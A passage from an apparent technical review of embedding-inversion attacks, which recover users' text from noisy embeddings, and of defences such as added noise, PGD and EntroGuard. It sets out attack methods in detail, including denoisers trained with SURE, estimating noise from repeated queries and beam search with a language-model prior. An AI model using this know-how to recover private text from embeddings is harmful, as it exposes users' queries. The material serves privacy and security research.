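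These results are enough to reject noise at σ = 0.01 as a defence for short search queries, regardless of how Vec2Text performs. An attacker with an ordinary language model and suitable training texts recovered more than a fifth of the Sentence-T5 queries word for word, at a noise level that already slightly reduces search quality.

The comparison under noise also doesn't show that GEIA is the stronger attack in general. At σ = 0.01, where Jin and colleagues mark Vec2Text as failing, Vec2Text scored 10.3 BLEU on GTR in the original noise experiment. The GPT-2 decoder scored 1.0 on GTR without noise. An attack can keep most of its score under noise because it is robust, or because it recovered only the easier parts of the text even without noise.

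### Coarse meaning and the language model's guesses

GEIA is probably robust because a one-pass decoder works mainly from the coarse meaning of the text, which noise of this size preserves, and the language model fills in the rest.

Noise at σ = 0.01 rarely makes two texts hard to tell apart unless their clean embeddings are almost identical. Texts on different subjects have embeddings much further apart than that, so a decoder can distinguish them even if it has learned only roughly which direction separates the two subjects.

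GEIA also avoids the shrinking signal that affects Vec2Text's corrector, because GEIA always receives the whole embedding. If the clean vector has length 1, it accounts for 93% of the noisy vector's squared length at σ = 0.01, although part of that may be a component that all embeddings share.

The noise still does some damage, because the matrix A can pick up noise from every direction. Clean embeddings barely vary in some directions, so training may adjust the corresponding entries of A very little, leaving them near their random starting values. Noise in those directions passes through A and disturbs the language model's input.

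A learned decoder can also use its language model to predict words that the noisy embedding no longer determines. After "what can you eat when you", a language model trained on search queries will give "have" a high probability with or without a precise embedding. But in the controls by Li and colleagues, GPT-2 recovered few of the words without an embedding. The language model's predictions become useful only once the embedding supplies the subject.

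If noise removed only detail, we would expect exact matches to fall faster than measures of meaning. Jin and colleagues measured meaning with BiNLI, which uses a separate model to judge whether the original text and its reconstruction imply each other. For Sentence-T5, noise lowered BiNLI by 12%, from 0.737 to 0.645, and exact matches by 35%.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single wrong word spoils an exact match. If a query had ten words and the decoder got each one right independently, an exact-match rate of 0.338 would mean 90% accuracy per word. If that accuracy fell to 86%, the exact-match rate would fall to 0.221. A small loss spread evenly over all words would therefore produce the same numbers.

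The decoder also recovered more complete queries than coarse meaning alone could explain. Some finer detail survives the noise, and GEIA evidently uses part of it. Short texts are easier to recover because they contain less information. At no more than 15 bits per token, an 11-token query needs at most 165 bits, while a unit-length embedding at this noise scale can carry at most about 1,460.

Not all one-pass decoders are as robust to noise as GEIA. The multilingual study's results for GTR suggest that noise badly damages the first guess of Vec2Text's decoder, unless the later corrections made the text worse.

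### Differences between the two tests

Jin and colleagues tested Vec2Text on one encoder, GTR, and GEIA on four others, but the choice of encoder can decide the outcome. Vec2Text kept most of its BLEU at σ = 0.01 on multilingual-e5-base, so the optimisation attack might have been given a tick with that encoder.

Chen and colleagues ran ALGEN on GTR embeddings. At σ = 0.01, it kept 92% of its ROUGE-L, while Vec2Text kept 13% of its BLEU in the original test. At least one learned decoder can therefore still recover text from GTR embeddings with this much noise, so the difference between encoders can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different texts and scores, and ALGEN's map had probably adapted to the noise.

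The decoders also trained on different texts. GEIA's decoder trained on 95% of each collection and attacked the remaining 5%, so it had seen hundreds of similar queries for many of its targets. The usual Vec2Text model for GTR trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages, and it loses accuracy on texts of other lengths and kinds. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Vec2Text seems to have been weak even before any defence was applied. Its baseline BiNLI on MS MARCO, apparently measured without a defence, was 0.477, while GEIA's was between 0.64 and 0.74. An attack that recovers nearly every text exactly would score close to 1.

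The choice of BLEU-2 matters less. It gives higher scores than ordinary BLEU, with 0.65 instead of 0.60 for the noisy diarrhea example and scores roughly 30% higher in Li and colleagues' results for GEIA. GEIA's 0.605 therefore can't be compared fairly with Vec2Text's scores elsewhere, but the choice of metric can't explain why one attack kept 88% of its score and the other 13%. Exact matches don't depend on the version of BLEU.

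Jin and colleagues do not say what score earns a tick in their table. If the threshold were a BLEU of 10 out of 100, Vec2Text's 10.3 at σ = 0.01 would have counted as a success. The noise levels they tested are also ten times apart, so the table would look the same whether Vec2Text began to fail at σ = 0.009 and GEIA at 0.011, or Vec2Text at 0.002 and GEIA at 0.09. ALGEN's results at intermediate levels suggest that learned decoders lose most of their advantage between 0.01 and 0.05, so the two families of attack may differ in noise tolerance by much less than a factor of ten.

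The same σ may not have meant the same noise relative to vector length either. If the GTR vectors were as short as Wang and colleagues' figures imply for their study, and Sentence-T5 and MPNet produced unit-length vectors, then the relative noise was about 1.5 times as high for Vec2Text as for GEIA on either of those two models.

Wang and colleagues wrote in the same year that noise largely defeats generative attacks, a group in which they include Vec2Text. They included ZSinvert as the baseline that resists noise. Neither paper directly compared GEIA, a pure decoder, with ZSinvert, a pure search method.

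### Why SimCSE's scores barely move

Noise had almost no effect on GEIA when the encoder was SimCSE-BERT. The exact-match rate fell from 0.3197 to 0.3187 on MS MARCO and from 0.1897 to 0.1890 on PersonaChat. SimCSE's embeddings may be unusually easy to decode under noise. A simpler possible explanation is that their norms are much greater than 1, which would make noise at σ = 0.01 tiny in comparison.

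Jin and colleagues do not state the length of the vectors, but their other results support the second reason. They also tested PGD, which moves the embedding in a direction chosen to confuse one particular decoder, at the same nominal strength of 0.01. On PersonaChat it cut ROUGE from 0.462 to 0.096 for Sentence-T5, but only from 0.470 to 0.308 for SimCSE. Their own defence limits the change in cosine instead of fixing an absolute size, so it makes larger changes to longer vectors. It reduced ROUGE to almost zero for SimCSE, as it did for the other encoders.

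The two fixed-size perturbations were thus weakest on SimCSE, while the one that scales with the vector worked normally. We would expect this if SimCSE's embeddings were not normalised, but we would have to measure their lengths to know.

A fixed σ can mislead because its effect on cosine similarity depends on a vector's length and number of dimensions. Jin and colleagues allow cosine similarity to fall by up to 0.036 and describe this as equivalent to noise at σ = 0.01, but that holds only for unit-length vectors with 768 dimensions. The same noise would lower the cosine similarity of a 1,024-dimensional vector of length 10 by only 0.0005. The SimCSE row may therefore reflect embeddings with hardly any relative noise, so it is poor evidence that learned decoders are robust.

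### Three attacks on the same noisy embeddings

Tsai and colleagues ran a better-matched comparison while testing their defence, which protects chosen concepts. They attacked embeddings of the same sentences, produced by default with the GTR encoder, using Vec2Text, GEIA and a small classifier that predicts which words occur in the text. They retrained each attack on embeddings protected by each defence, so all three attackers were adaptive. The next table shows the percentage of sensitive words, mainly named entities, that each attack recovered when the defence was evenly spread noise from metric differential privacy.

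| Attack | No noise | Epsilon = 10 | Epsilon = 5 | Share kept at epsilon = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | 60.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 37% |
| GEIA | 25.3 | 20.6 | 12.3 | 81% |
| Word classifier | 53.2 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 62% |

GEIA kept the largest share of its score under noise, which agrees with Jin and colleagues. But it started far behind Vec2Text. It still recovered slightly fewer sensitive words at epsilon = 10, and overtook Vec2Text only at epsilon = 5. Which of the two is the greater threat therefore depends on the noise level, even with the same texts and encoder.

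The word classifier recovered the most at both noise levels, although it contains no language model and can't write a sentence. An attack can evidently recover individual names from noisy embeddings without a language model's ability to fill gaps. A defender who tested only attacks that write fluent text would have underestimated the leak.

Vec2Text's large loss may not be due to its correction loop. Of Vec2Text's models, Tsai and colleagues cite only the first decoder, and they describe fine-tuning a single model, so they may have run Vec2Text without its corrector. If so, all three attacks worked in one pass, and one-pass decoders can differ under noise as much as the two families do in Jin and colleagues' table.

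The noise in this comparison was also too strong for good search. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, NDCG@10 fell from 33.6 out of 100 to 21.7 at epsilon = 10 and to 10.6 at epsilon = 5. These settings can't be converted to σ with the mechanism's formula. At epsilon = 10, the formula gives noise 77 times as long as a unit-length embedding, which would have made both search and text recovery far worse than they were. The noise in the experiment must therefore have been smaller relative to the embeddings.

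At epsilon = 20, search on FiQA kept 96% of its quality. Tsai and colleagues report results only for Vec2Text at that setting, and it still recovered 38.2% of the sensitive words, nearly two-thirds of what it recovered without noise. Even Vec2Text, the attack that noise is supposed to stop, can therefore recover many names after retraining, at a noise level that leaves search usable.

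## Decoders that learn or remove the noise

Tsai and colleagues' results suggest that retraining can restore much of the performance an attack loses to noise. How much it restores depends on what information the noise has destroyed and how well the attacker's model learns to use the rest.

### What a decoder learns from noisy pairs

Suppose an attacker collects texts x with their noisy embeddings y and trains a decoder q to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log q(x | y). This average has two parts:

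average loss = H(X | Y) + average of KL(p(· | y) ‖ q(· | y)).

Here p(x | y), the posterior, is the true probability that the noisy embedding y came from the text x. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the text that remains once the attacker has y, and no decoder can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only if they match. Training therefore pushes the decoder towards the posterior.

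By Bayes' rule, the posterior under Gaussian noise is

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖y − f(x)‖² / 2σ²).

The logarithm of a text's posterior probability, given the noisy embedding, is, up to a constant, the best score for ranking candidates in an optimisation attack. A search has to calculate this score for each text it tries, while a decoder learns it from examples. No attack can do better on average than one that uses the true posterior. To maximise exact matches, the attacker outputs the most probable text, and to maximise another measure, such as token F1, the text with the highest expected value of that measure.

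For example, if texts A and B have clean embeddings 0.02 apart and A is four times as common, a noisy embedding might fall on the line between them, 0.015 from A and 0.005 from B. At σ = 0.01, the distances favour B by a factor of e ≈ 2.7, but A is still the better guess, with a probability of 60%. The decoder can learn this without the formula, because about 60% of the training pairs whose noisy embeddings fall at that point have text A, and the cross-entropy is lowest when the decoder gives A that probability.

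Noise that does not depend on the text therefore becomes part of the training data. If the encoder is open, the attacker can add fresh noise each time the decoder processes a text. If the service adds the noise, the attacker can train on its outputs without knowing σ, because they already contain the right kind of noise. *SpliTEE* (2026), a system that adds noise to the internal vectors it sends to an untrusted GPU, tests against this attacker. Its "noise-oblivious" attacker uses a decoder trained without noise, while its "noise-aware" attacker trains further with the system's own noise mechanism and epsilon.

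### Why real decoders fall short

Sometimes the noise removes information the decoder needs. If swapping one surname for another barely changes the embedding, both names remain plausible once noise is added, and the decoder can do no better than choose the more common one. More training will not help, and the output may be a fluent sentence with the wrong name.

Other failures come from the attacker's model. A decoder learns the posterior for the texts it trained on, so it can perform badly when the hidden text has a different subject or length. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (Tachella and Davies, 2026) describes the same problem in networks that recover images from noisy measurements. Training approximates the best possible estimate when there is enough data and the network is flexible enough, but such networks perform poorly on data unlike their training examples.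 A decoder can also be too small, or train too briefly, to learn which of 768 directions to ignore.

You can't tell from a low score which of these happened. For example, the Vec2Text model that Zhuang and colleagues retrained on noise also did badly on clean embeddings, where nothing was missing. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tried a different approach, DAEI (denoising-aware embedding inversion), which removes part of the noise before Vec2Text processes the embedding.

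### Measuring the noise

The denoiser needs the noise scale, which the attacker measures with repeated queries. From n noisy embeddings y₁, …, yₙ of one text, with average ȳ, it calculates

σ̂² = Σ ‖yⱼ − ȳ‖² / (d(n − 1)).

The clean embedding is the same in every copy, so it cancels. With two copies, the formula reduces to σ̂ = ‖y₁ − y₂‖ / √(2d). If two 768-dimensional copies are 0.392 apart, σ̂ is 0.392 / 39.2 = 0.01. Two requests are enough for a standard error of about 2.6%, because each of the 768 coordinates provides a separate measurement.

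### Training a denoiser without clean embeddings

A denoiser is a network h that takes a noisy embedding y and estimates the clean embedding z. The obvious way to train it is to minimise ‖h(y) − z‖², but Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker never receives z. They use a result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), to calculate the average error without it. Since z = y − ε, the error expands to

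‖h(y) − z‖² = ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2ε · (h(y) − y) + ‖ε‖².

The attacker can calculate the first term, and the last one averages dσ². The middle term contains the unknown noise, but for Gaussian noise Stein proved that

E[ε · h(y)] = σ² E[div h(y)].

The divergence, div h(y), adds up how fast each output coordinate changes when the same input coordinate changes. The average of ε · y is dσ², so the whole expression has the same average as

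SURE = ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ².

Every term in this formula can be computed from the noisy embedding and σ. A denoiser that returns its input unchanged has a first term of zero and a divergence of d, so SURE is dσ², which is correct because all the noise remains. Copying the input would seem perfect without the divergence term, which penalises a network for passing on small random changes.

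In DAEI, the network predicts only the correction h(y) − y. Calculating the network's divergence exactly would take 768 derivatives for every embedding, so the attack estimates it by averaging v · Jv over five random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1. The matrix J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs.

An attacker who can repeat queries can use a simpler method, Noise2Noise, which trains a network with one noisy copy of an embedding as the input and another as the target. The noise in the target averages to zero and is independent of the input, so the network can't learn to predict it. Tachella and Davies prove that the average loss equals the error against the clean target plus a constant.

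Wang and colleagues' attacker could use Noise2Noise, which they set aside because multiple noisy copies of an embedding are usually unavailable in practice. The attacker already repeats queries to measure σ, and could do the same for its training texts. Embedding 7 million training texts twice would cost about $98 at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote, if the texts averaged 70 tokens. The DAEI results therefore assume an artificially restricted attacker, and one who uses repeated queries or an open encoder could do better.

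### Fitting the denoiser to the text

The denoiser with the lowest squared error returns the average of all plausible clean embeddings. If the hidden text is equally likely to mention Anna or Emma, that average may match neither version. Wang and colleagues therefore train in stages. They train the denoiser alone, then train Vec2Text's first decoder on its output, and then tune both together on

SURE + λ · cross-entropy.

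The cross-entropy loss trains the denoiser to keep differences that help the decoder choose the right words. When its update to the denoiser's parameters conflicts with that of the denoising objective, the attack removes the part that would undo the denoising.

The last stage trains the corrector. The attack passes both the target embedding and the embedding of the current guess through the tuned denoiser, so the corrector compares two denoised vectors. This reduces the doubled noise that disrupts Vec2Text's correction loop. The loop stops when a revision improves the cosine by less than 0.001, which limits how long it spends fitting the remaining noise.

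### Results at σ = 0.01

Wang and colleagues trained on up to 7 million texts from the same search and question-answering sources as their test texts, which were at most 32 tokens long. The table gives their results for GTR-base on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Test embeddings | BLEU | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text trained on clean embeddings | Clean | 0.625 | 0.866 | 0.870 |
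| Vec2Text trained on clean embeddings | Noisy | 0.135 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings | Noisy | 0.192 | 0.581 | 0.566 |
| Denoiser and Vec2Text, trained separately | Noisy | 0.362 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Denoiser and Vec2Text, tuned together (DAEI) | Noisy | 0.488 | 0.772 | 0.779 |

Training on noise added only 0.057 to the static attacker's BLEU. The separate denoiser added another 0.170, and joint tuning added a further 0.126. The final score was two and a half times that of the noise-trained model and 78% of the score on clean embeddings. A defender who had tested noisy embeddings against only the static and noise-trained attackers would have seriously underestimated the leak.

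The pattern on GTE-base is similar, with lower scores. BLEU was 0.125 after training on noise and 0.315 with DAEI. The DAEI score is 72% of the clean score, a smaller share than on GTR-base, even though the noise is shorter relative to GTE-base's vectors. This makes sense if a component shared by all texts makes up much of those vectors' length, because the noise is then larger relative to the part that distinguishes texts.

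DAEI also works on kinds of text that it did not train on. The next table gives BLEU for five such collections.

| Collection | Clean embeddings | Noisy, trained on noise | Noisy, DAEI | Share of clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news articles) | 0.102 | 0.053 | 0.079 | 77% |
| Anthropic toxic prompts | 0.811 | 0.213 | 0.722 | 89% |
| Python coding tasks | 0.673 | 0.193 | 0.508 | 75% |
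| Climate-FEVER (claims about climate) | 0.535 | 0.138 | 0.349 | 65% |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 0.669 | 0.174 | 0.487 | 73% |

The attack recovers little from AG News. Vec2Text also does badly there on clean embeddings, so noise isn't the main reason. Wang and colleagues point to the length of the news items, which average about 61 tokens, compared with 22 to 30 in the other collections. Noise gave almost no protection to the toxic prompts, where token F1 was 0.888 with noise and 0.891 without it.

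### Why a weak denoiser recovers so much text

The denoiser removes little of the noise. Before joint tuning, it reduced the squared distance to the clean embedding by 29.2% on GTR-base and 23.8% on GTE-base. Part of that reduction comes from shortening the vectors, which doesn't change their direction. The average cosine with the clean embedding rose from 0.918 to 0.932 on GTR-base and from 0.966 to 0.973 on GTE-base, which implies that the squared sideways error, relative to the vector's length, fell by only about 20% on both encoders.

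A denoiser also can't add information about the text, because it calculates its output from the noisy embedding alone. A perfect decoder trained on noisy pairs would therefore gain nothing from a denoiser. The extra text that DAEI recovers must have been recoverable from the noisy embeddings, even though the noise-trained Vec2Text did not recover it. This is consistent with the information limit for GTR-base at this noise scale, which is more than twice what any 32-token text requires.

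Such a small change may help the decoder so much because the wording depends on only some directions, while squared error counts them all equally. After joint tuning, the denoiser left slightly more squared error, yet the text improved. This suggests that which noise the attack removes matters more than how much it removes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the decoder was also trained further in that stage.

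The correction loop may enlarge a small gain, since a better guess gives the corrector a better starting point for the next round. But if the denoiser works equally well on both sides of the comparison, the noise in their difference falls only from 0.39 to about 0.33. Wang and colleagues do not score the first guess and the corrected text separately, so the loop's contribution is unknown.

DAEI also has an extra network and an extra stage of training. A useful control would give the noise-trained Vec2Text the same additions without SURE. If it then scored close to 0.488, the larger model and longer training would explain the gain and a separate denoising step would be unnecessary, though the noisy embeddings leak the text in either case.

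Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the denoiser moves noisy embeddings back to the region that clean embeddings occupy. As evidence, they estimate the number of dimensions in which embeddings vary locally. Noise raised this estimate from 47.65 to 51.15, and the tuned denoiser returned it to 47.65. But the denoised embeddings still contain around 70% of the original squared error, so the estimate is too insensitive to show that they are back in that region. If clean embeddings varied in only 48 known directions, an ideal denoiser could remove about 94% of the error. Either clean embeddings vary in many more directions overall, or attackers could improve their denoisers considerably.

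### Noise on sequences of token vectors

Some systems send a separate vector for every token, usually so that a language model on a remote server can process a prompt without receiving its text. The user's device looks up each token's vector in the model's embedding table, adds noise and sends the sequence. *BeamClean* attacks this setup by combining the noisy vectors with knowledge of the language.

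The attacker's task is much easier with one vector per token than with one embedding for the whole text. For a text of 32 tokens, the attacker makes 32 much smaller choices instead of having to find the right sequence among about 10¹⁴⁴. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which attacks the vectors in a model's last layer, also works one position at a time and measures exact recovery of tokens.

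The simplest attack chooses the table entry nearest to each noisy vector. If the table has 128,256 entries, as in Llama 3.2 1B, and every wrong entry is at the same distance D from the right one, the expected number of wrong entries that are closer is about 128,256 · Φ(−D/2σ). This reaches 1 at σ ≈ 0.116D. At that noise level, the noise vector in 768 dimensions is 3.2 times as long as D. Distances vary in real tables, so some tokens are easier to confuse, but the noise usually has to be very large before this attack fails.

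The attacker can also use the neighbouring words. Suppose the noisy vector for the word after "The patient has high blood" fits "pleasure" 50 times as well as "pressure". If a language model assigns "pressure" 10,000 times the probability of "pleasure" after those words, the combined evidence favours "pressure" by 200 to 1.

Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025), in *BeamClean*, built an attack around this calculation. The attacker has the noisy vectors y₁, …, y_T and the embedding table, but does not know the noise settings θ. For each possible sequence of tokens w₁, …, w_T, the score is

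∏ π(yₜ | x(wₜ); θ) · P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

Here x(wₜ) is the clean vector for a token, π is the probability of the noisy vector given the clean one, and P comes from a language model. In principle, the attacker chooses the θ that makes the observed vectors most probable across all sequences, then finds the sequence with the highest score. There are too many sequences to do this exactly, so BeamClean uses a beam search and re-estimates θ at each position.

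An attacker can estimate the noise scale σ from one sequence without repeating a query. Once it has correctly decoded 32 tokens of 768 dimensions each, it has 24,576 measurements of the noise, enough to estimate σ to within about 0.5%.

Kale and colleagues compared BeamClean with the nearest-entry attack on sentences from a collection of news paraphrases. With Gaussian noise at a nominal epsilon of 15, BeamClean recovered 74.3% of tokens and the nearest-entry attack recovered 42.1%. With Laplace noise, which has more extreme values, they recovered 86% and 18% at an epsilon of 8.5. In a collection of prompts containing personal information, BeamClean recovered 60% of the personal details at the same setting and the nearest-entry attack recovered 1.9%, so a defender who tested only the nearest-entry attack would have thought the prompts almost completely protected.

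The language model and the embedding table can come from different systems. BeamClean recovered 77% of tokens from GPT-2 vectors at an epsilon of about 9.6, using a Llama model for the language probabilities, while the baseline attack recovered 17%. But this test restricted the vocabulary to tokens that occurred in the collection, which made both attacks easier.

The epsilon values don't give meaningful guarantees for the Gaussian noise, because the formula behind them is valid only for epsilon below 1. The noise may also be too strong for practical use. Roberts, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025) tested constant Gaussian noise on Llama 3.2 1B in *Learning Obfuscations Of LLM Embedding Sequences*. At every epsilon below 42, the model's average benchmark score fell by about 20 percentage points. Above 42, its performance began to improve, but the nearest-entry attack recovered practically every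 token. If both studies calculated epsilon in the same way, BeamClean's advantage on Gaussian noise appears at settings where the language model has lost much of its usefulness.

The four BeamClean researchers all work at Protopia AI and also proposed the Stained Glass Transform, a learned defence that adjusts the noise to the input, so they have a commercial interest in showing that constant noise fails. Their code is public and the attack follows from ordinary probability, so the basic result doesn't depend on trusting them. Their conclusion that learned noise is necessary has less support, because BeamClean tested only constant noise. Roberts and colleagues later ran BeamClean against their own defence and found that it did no better than the nearest-entry attack, but they did not test a decoder trained on the defence's outputs.

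### Larger, varying or secret noise

A defender might respond to DAEI by adding more noise. Wang and colleagues took the version trained at σ = 0.01 and, without retraining it, tested it on GTR embeddings with other noise scales.

| Test σ | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.493 | 0.782 |
| 0.010 | 0.488 | 0.772 |
| 0.015 | 0.463 | 0.758 |
| 0.020 | 0.397 | 0.720 |

Doubling σ to 0.02 reduced BLEU by 19%, and training the attack for that level might recover some of the loss. The information limit for GTR-base at σ = 0.02 is about 470 bits, close to what 32 random tokens require and more than ordinary English of that length requires. Halving σ to 0.005 hardly helped the attack, although the embedding then carries much more information. At low noise, the attack's training limits the BLEU score more than the noise does.

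Larger noise also makes search less accurate. In the earlier example with two documents scoring 0.72 and 0.70, doubling the noise on the query to σ = 0.02 raises the chance that they swap ranks from less than 0.1% to 6%. Wang and colleagues did not measure search quality, so their results do not show whether some noise scale above 0.02 stops DAEI and still leaves search usable.

Another response is to draw a different σ for each embedding, for example between 0.005 and 0.015, so that the attacker knows only the average. The sweep suggests this does little, since DAEI works across that whole range without adjustment. An attacker can also train on pairs with the same mixture of noise scales. The average noise power is about the same as with a constant σ of 0.0104, and texts that receive σ = 0.005 get less protection.

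An attacker can also roughly estimate the amount of noise from a single embedding. If clean embeddings have length 1, the squared length of a noisy one is about 1 + σ²d, which is 1.02 at σ = 0.005 and 1.17 at σ = 0.015. It varies randomly by only about 0.01 at the lower noise level and 0.03 at the higher one. Rescaling the noisy vectors to length 1 would prevent this estimate, but the attacker could still measure the noise in directions where clean embeddings barely vary.

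The defender could also keep σ secret and always return the same noisy vector for the same text, so that the attacker can't measure σ by repeating a query. But each different text has its own noise, so millions of texts still give the attacker valid training pairs. The attacker can also train a denoiser without knowing σ. *UNSURE* (2024) trains one for images by requiring the denoiser's average divergence to be zero, which prevents the network from copying its input. *Learning to Recorrupt* (2026) removes the need to know the shape of the noise. Tachella and Davies caution that such methods perform worse than training with clean targets, and none of the three works tests text embeddings.

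Secrecy helps more if it stops the attacker from collecting matching pairs of texts and embeddings. To try to prevent this, Zhuang and colleagues give each user a different secret transformation. But with enough leaked pairs from the victim, an attacker could fit a map that undoes the transformation, much as ALGEN maps one encoder's embeddings to another's.

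## Perturbations designed against a particular decoder

Enough noise stops any decoder, but it also degrades search. Random noise at σ = 0.01 moves a unit-length embedding by about 0.28, in a direction unrelated to how a decoder works. A defender can get more protection from a change of the same size by calculating which direction would most increase a decoder's errors.

Perturbations designed against a particular decoder give much lower leakage scores than plain noise, but most of these scores come from static decoders trained only on clean embeddings.

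### Following a decoder's gradient

The simplest method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers first used to make image classifiers fail. The defender needs a decoder that writes text from the clean embedding z. Let L be this decoder's cross-entropy on the true text. Starting from a perturbation δ = 0, the defender repeats

δ ← P(δ + η · ∇L(z + δ)).

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and η sets the step size. If δ exceeds a chosen size limit, P shrinks it to that limit. After several steps, the embedding has moved to a nearby point where this decoder makes serious errors.

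*MemGuard* (2019) used a similar idea to hide whether a record was in a classifier's training data. It added noise to the classifier's confidence scores to mislead an attacker's model. On one image collection, noise of size 0.3 reduced one attack to random guessing, but doing the same to the other attacks took noise of size 0.7.

Direction matters because a small change δ to the embedding raises the loss by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss at the clean embedding. Gaussian noise changes the loss by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖g‖. A perturbation of the same length, σ√d, that points along g raises the loss by about σ√d‖g‖, which is about 28 times that standard deviation when d = 768.

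The attacker's decoder will have a different gradient. If the cosine between that gradient and g is ρ, the factor falls from 28 to 28ρ. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude 0.036 or so, which reduces the factor to about 1. A perturbation designed against one decoder may therefore affect an unrelated decoder no more than random noise does.

Jin and colleagues tested PGD against GEIA, the one-pass decoder, at a nominal strength of 0.01. The table gives their results for questions typed into Bing. BiNLI is their score for shared meaning.

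| Encoder | Exact match, clean | Exact match, PGD | BiNLI, clean | BiNLI, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5 | 0.338 | 0.000 | 0.737 | 0.168 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.320 | 0.041 | 0.643 | 0.442 |
| MPNet | 0.248 | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.239 |
| RoBERTa | 0.217 | 0.000 | 0.710 | 0.153 |

PGD stopped nearly all exact recovery but left some of the meaning recoverable. GEIA reconstructed the question about what to eat during an attack of diarrhoea as "what can diarrhea meal be", which still reveals the illness.

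Protection was much weaker on SimCSE, where 69% of the meaning score survived, compared with 22% to 35% on the other encoders. As with random noise, this could be because SimCSE's vectors are long, which would make the perturbation relatively small. But length may not be the whole explanation. PGD also reduced SimCSE's search quality on a fact-checking collection by 20%, while random noise of the same nominal strength had no effect, and a perturbation that was tiny relative to the vector should not cause such a drop.

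### How EntroGuard trains its perturbation

Jin and colleagues argue that PGD generalises poorly to unknown decoders, although they varied only the encoder in their published PGD tests. Their defence, EntroGuard, uses a surrogate decoder, a language model the defender trains on public text to stand in for the attacker's. Attackers may choose different language models, but nearly all are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers called blocks. EntroGuard therefore disrupts the surrogate's intermediate blocks as well as its final output.

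A transformer normally converts only the output of its last block into word probabilities. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier blocks:

pₖ = softmax(LN(bₖ) W).

Here bₖ is the output of block k, LN is the model's final normalisation step, and W converts the result into a score for every word. Jin and colleagues used this technique to find that, in its middle blocks, a decoder often settles on some of the correct words.

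EntroGuard is designed to make these intermediate predictions as uncertain as possible. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many words. With four possible words, the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while four equal probabilities have the maximum, 1.39. The entropy loss averages the entropy over the positions in the text and adds up these averages for the chosen blocks.

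A small network G, the generator, takes the clean embedding and returns a perturbed one. Training minimises

α · (1 − cos(z, G(z))) − β · L_entropy − γ · L_CE.

The first term keeps the new embedding close to the old one so that search still works. The entropy term makes the surrogate's blocks uncertain, and the cross-entropy L_CE pushes its final output away from the true text. During training, α falls from 1,200 to 300 while β rises from 1 to 2, gradually giving the generator more freedom to disrupt the surrogate.

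A final step limits the cosine distance (1 − cos) between the clean and protected embeddings to 0.036, which Jin and colleagues treat as equivalent to noise at σ = 0.01. If the generator's change exceeds this limit, EntroGuard shrinks the change by 5% at a time until it fits. If the change is below the limit, EntroGuard adds Gaussian noise to a random quarter of the coordinates, then shrinks the noise until the total change fits. Protected embeddings therefore end up about 15 degrees from the clean ones.

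The defender must train a separate generator for each encoder. Training one took about 200 minutes on one GPU, after five hours for the surrogate. The generator takes up 11 MB and adds about 7 milliseconds per query on a small device's processor.

### Near zero against GEIA, less effective against Vec2Text

Against a GEIA decoder built on GPT-2 Large, EntroGuard reduced BLEU-2 on the Bing questions from 0.691 to 0.000 for Sentence-T5 and from 0.680 to 0.003 for SimCSE. With the defence applied, MPNet leaked the most, with a BLEU-2 of 0.043 and a BiNLI of 0.139. Search quality on the same collection fell by 3% for Sentence-T5 and 7% for SimCSE, and rose slightly for the other two encoders.

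The entropy loss contributes less to EntroGuard than the name suggests. When Jin and colleagues removed either the entropy loss or the cross-entropy loss, ROUGE stayed below 0.02. Even the generator trained only to raise the surrogate's cross-entropy did much better than PGD, which has the same aim.

The transfer test used a surrogate and an attacker built from different language models. The table gives BLEU-2 scores for the Bing questions, apparently with Sentence-T5 embeddings.

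| Attacker's model | No defence | Surrogate: GPT-2 | Surrogate: DialoGPT | Surrogate: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.691 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DialoGPT | 0.666 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3 | 0.700 | 0.026 | 0.089 | 0.034 |

The zeros for GPT-2 and DialoGPT are weak evidence of transfer between models, because DialoGPT is a version of GPT-2 trained further on online conversations. Llama 3 is a better test, and it recovered more under every surrogate. Its highest score, 0.089 with DialoGPT as the surrogate, was still only 13% of its score without a defence, so much of the protection did transfer. But all three attackers trained on clean Sentence-T5 embeddings of similar text and write the text in one pass.

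Vec2Text differs more from the surrogate because it uses T5 and a correction loop. On GTR embeddings of the Bing questions, EntroGuard lowered Vec2Text's BiNLI, which measures meaning, from 0.477 to 0.229, leaving nearly half of the original score. Vec2Text recovered no question exactly, and its BLEU-2 was 0.095.

This reverses the pattern of plain noise, which stops Vec2Text but leaves GEIA working in Jin and colleagues' tests. But EntroGuard may be no weaker than noise against Vec2Text. Vec2Text's BLEU-2 against EntroGuard here is 9.5 out of 100, close to its BLEU of 10.3 in the original noise experiment at σ = 0.01. The texts and the versions of BLEU differ, but the scores are consistent with EntroGuard affecting Vec2Text about as much as random noise of the same size.

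### What a score of zero measures

A defender can raise a surrogate decoder's cross-entropy by destroying information about the text or by increasing the surrogate's own error. An attacker can reduce that error by retraining. The entropy loss has the same weakness because it measures the surrogate's uncertainty rather than the best possible decoder's.

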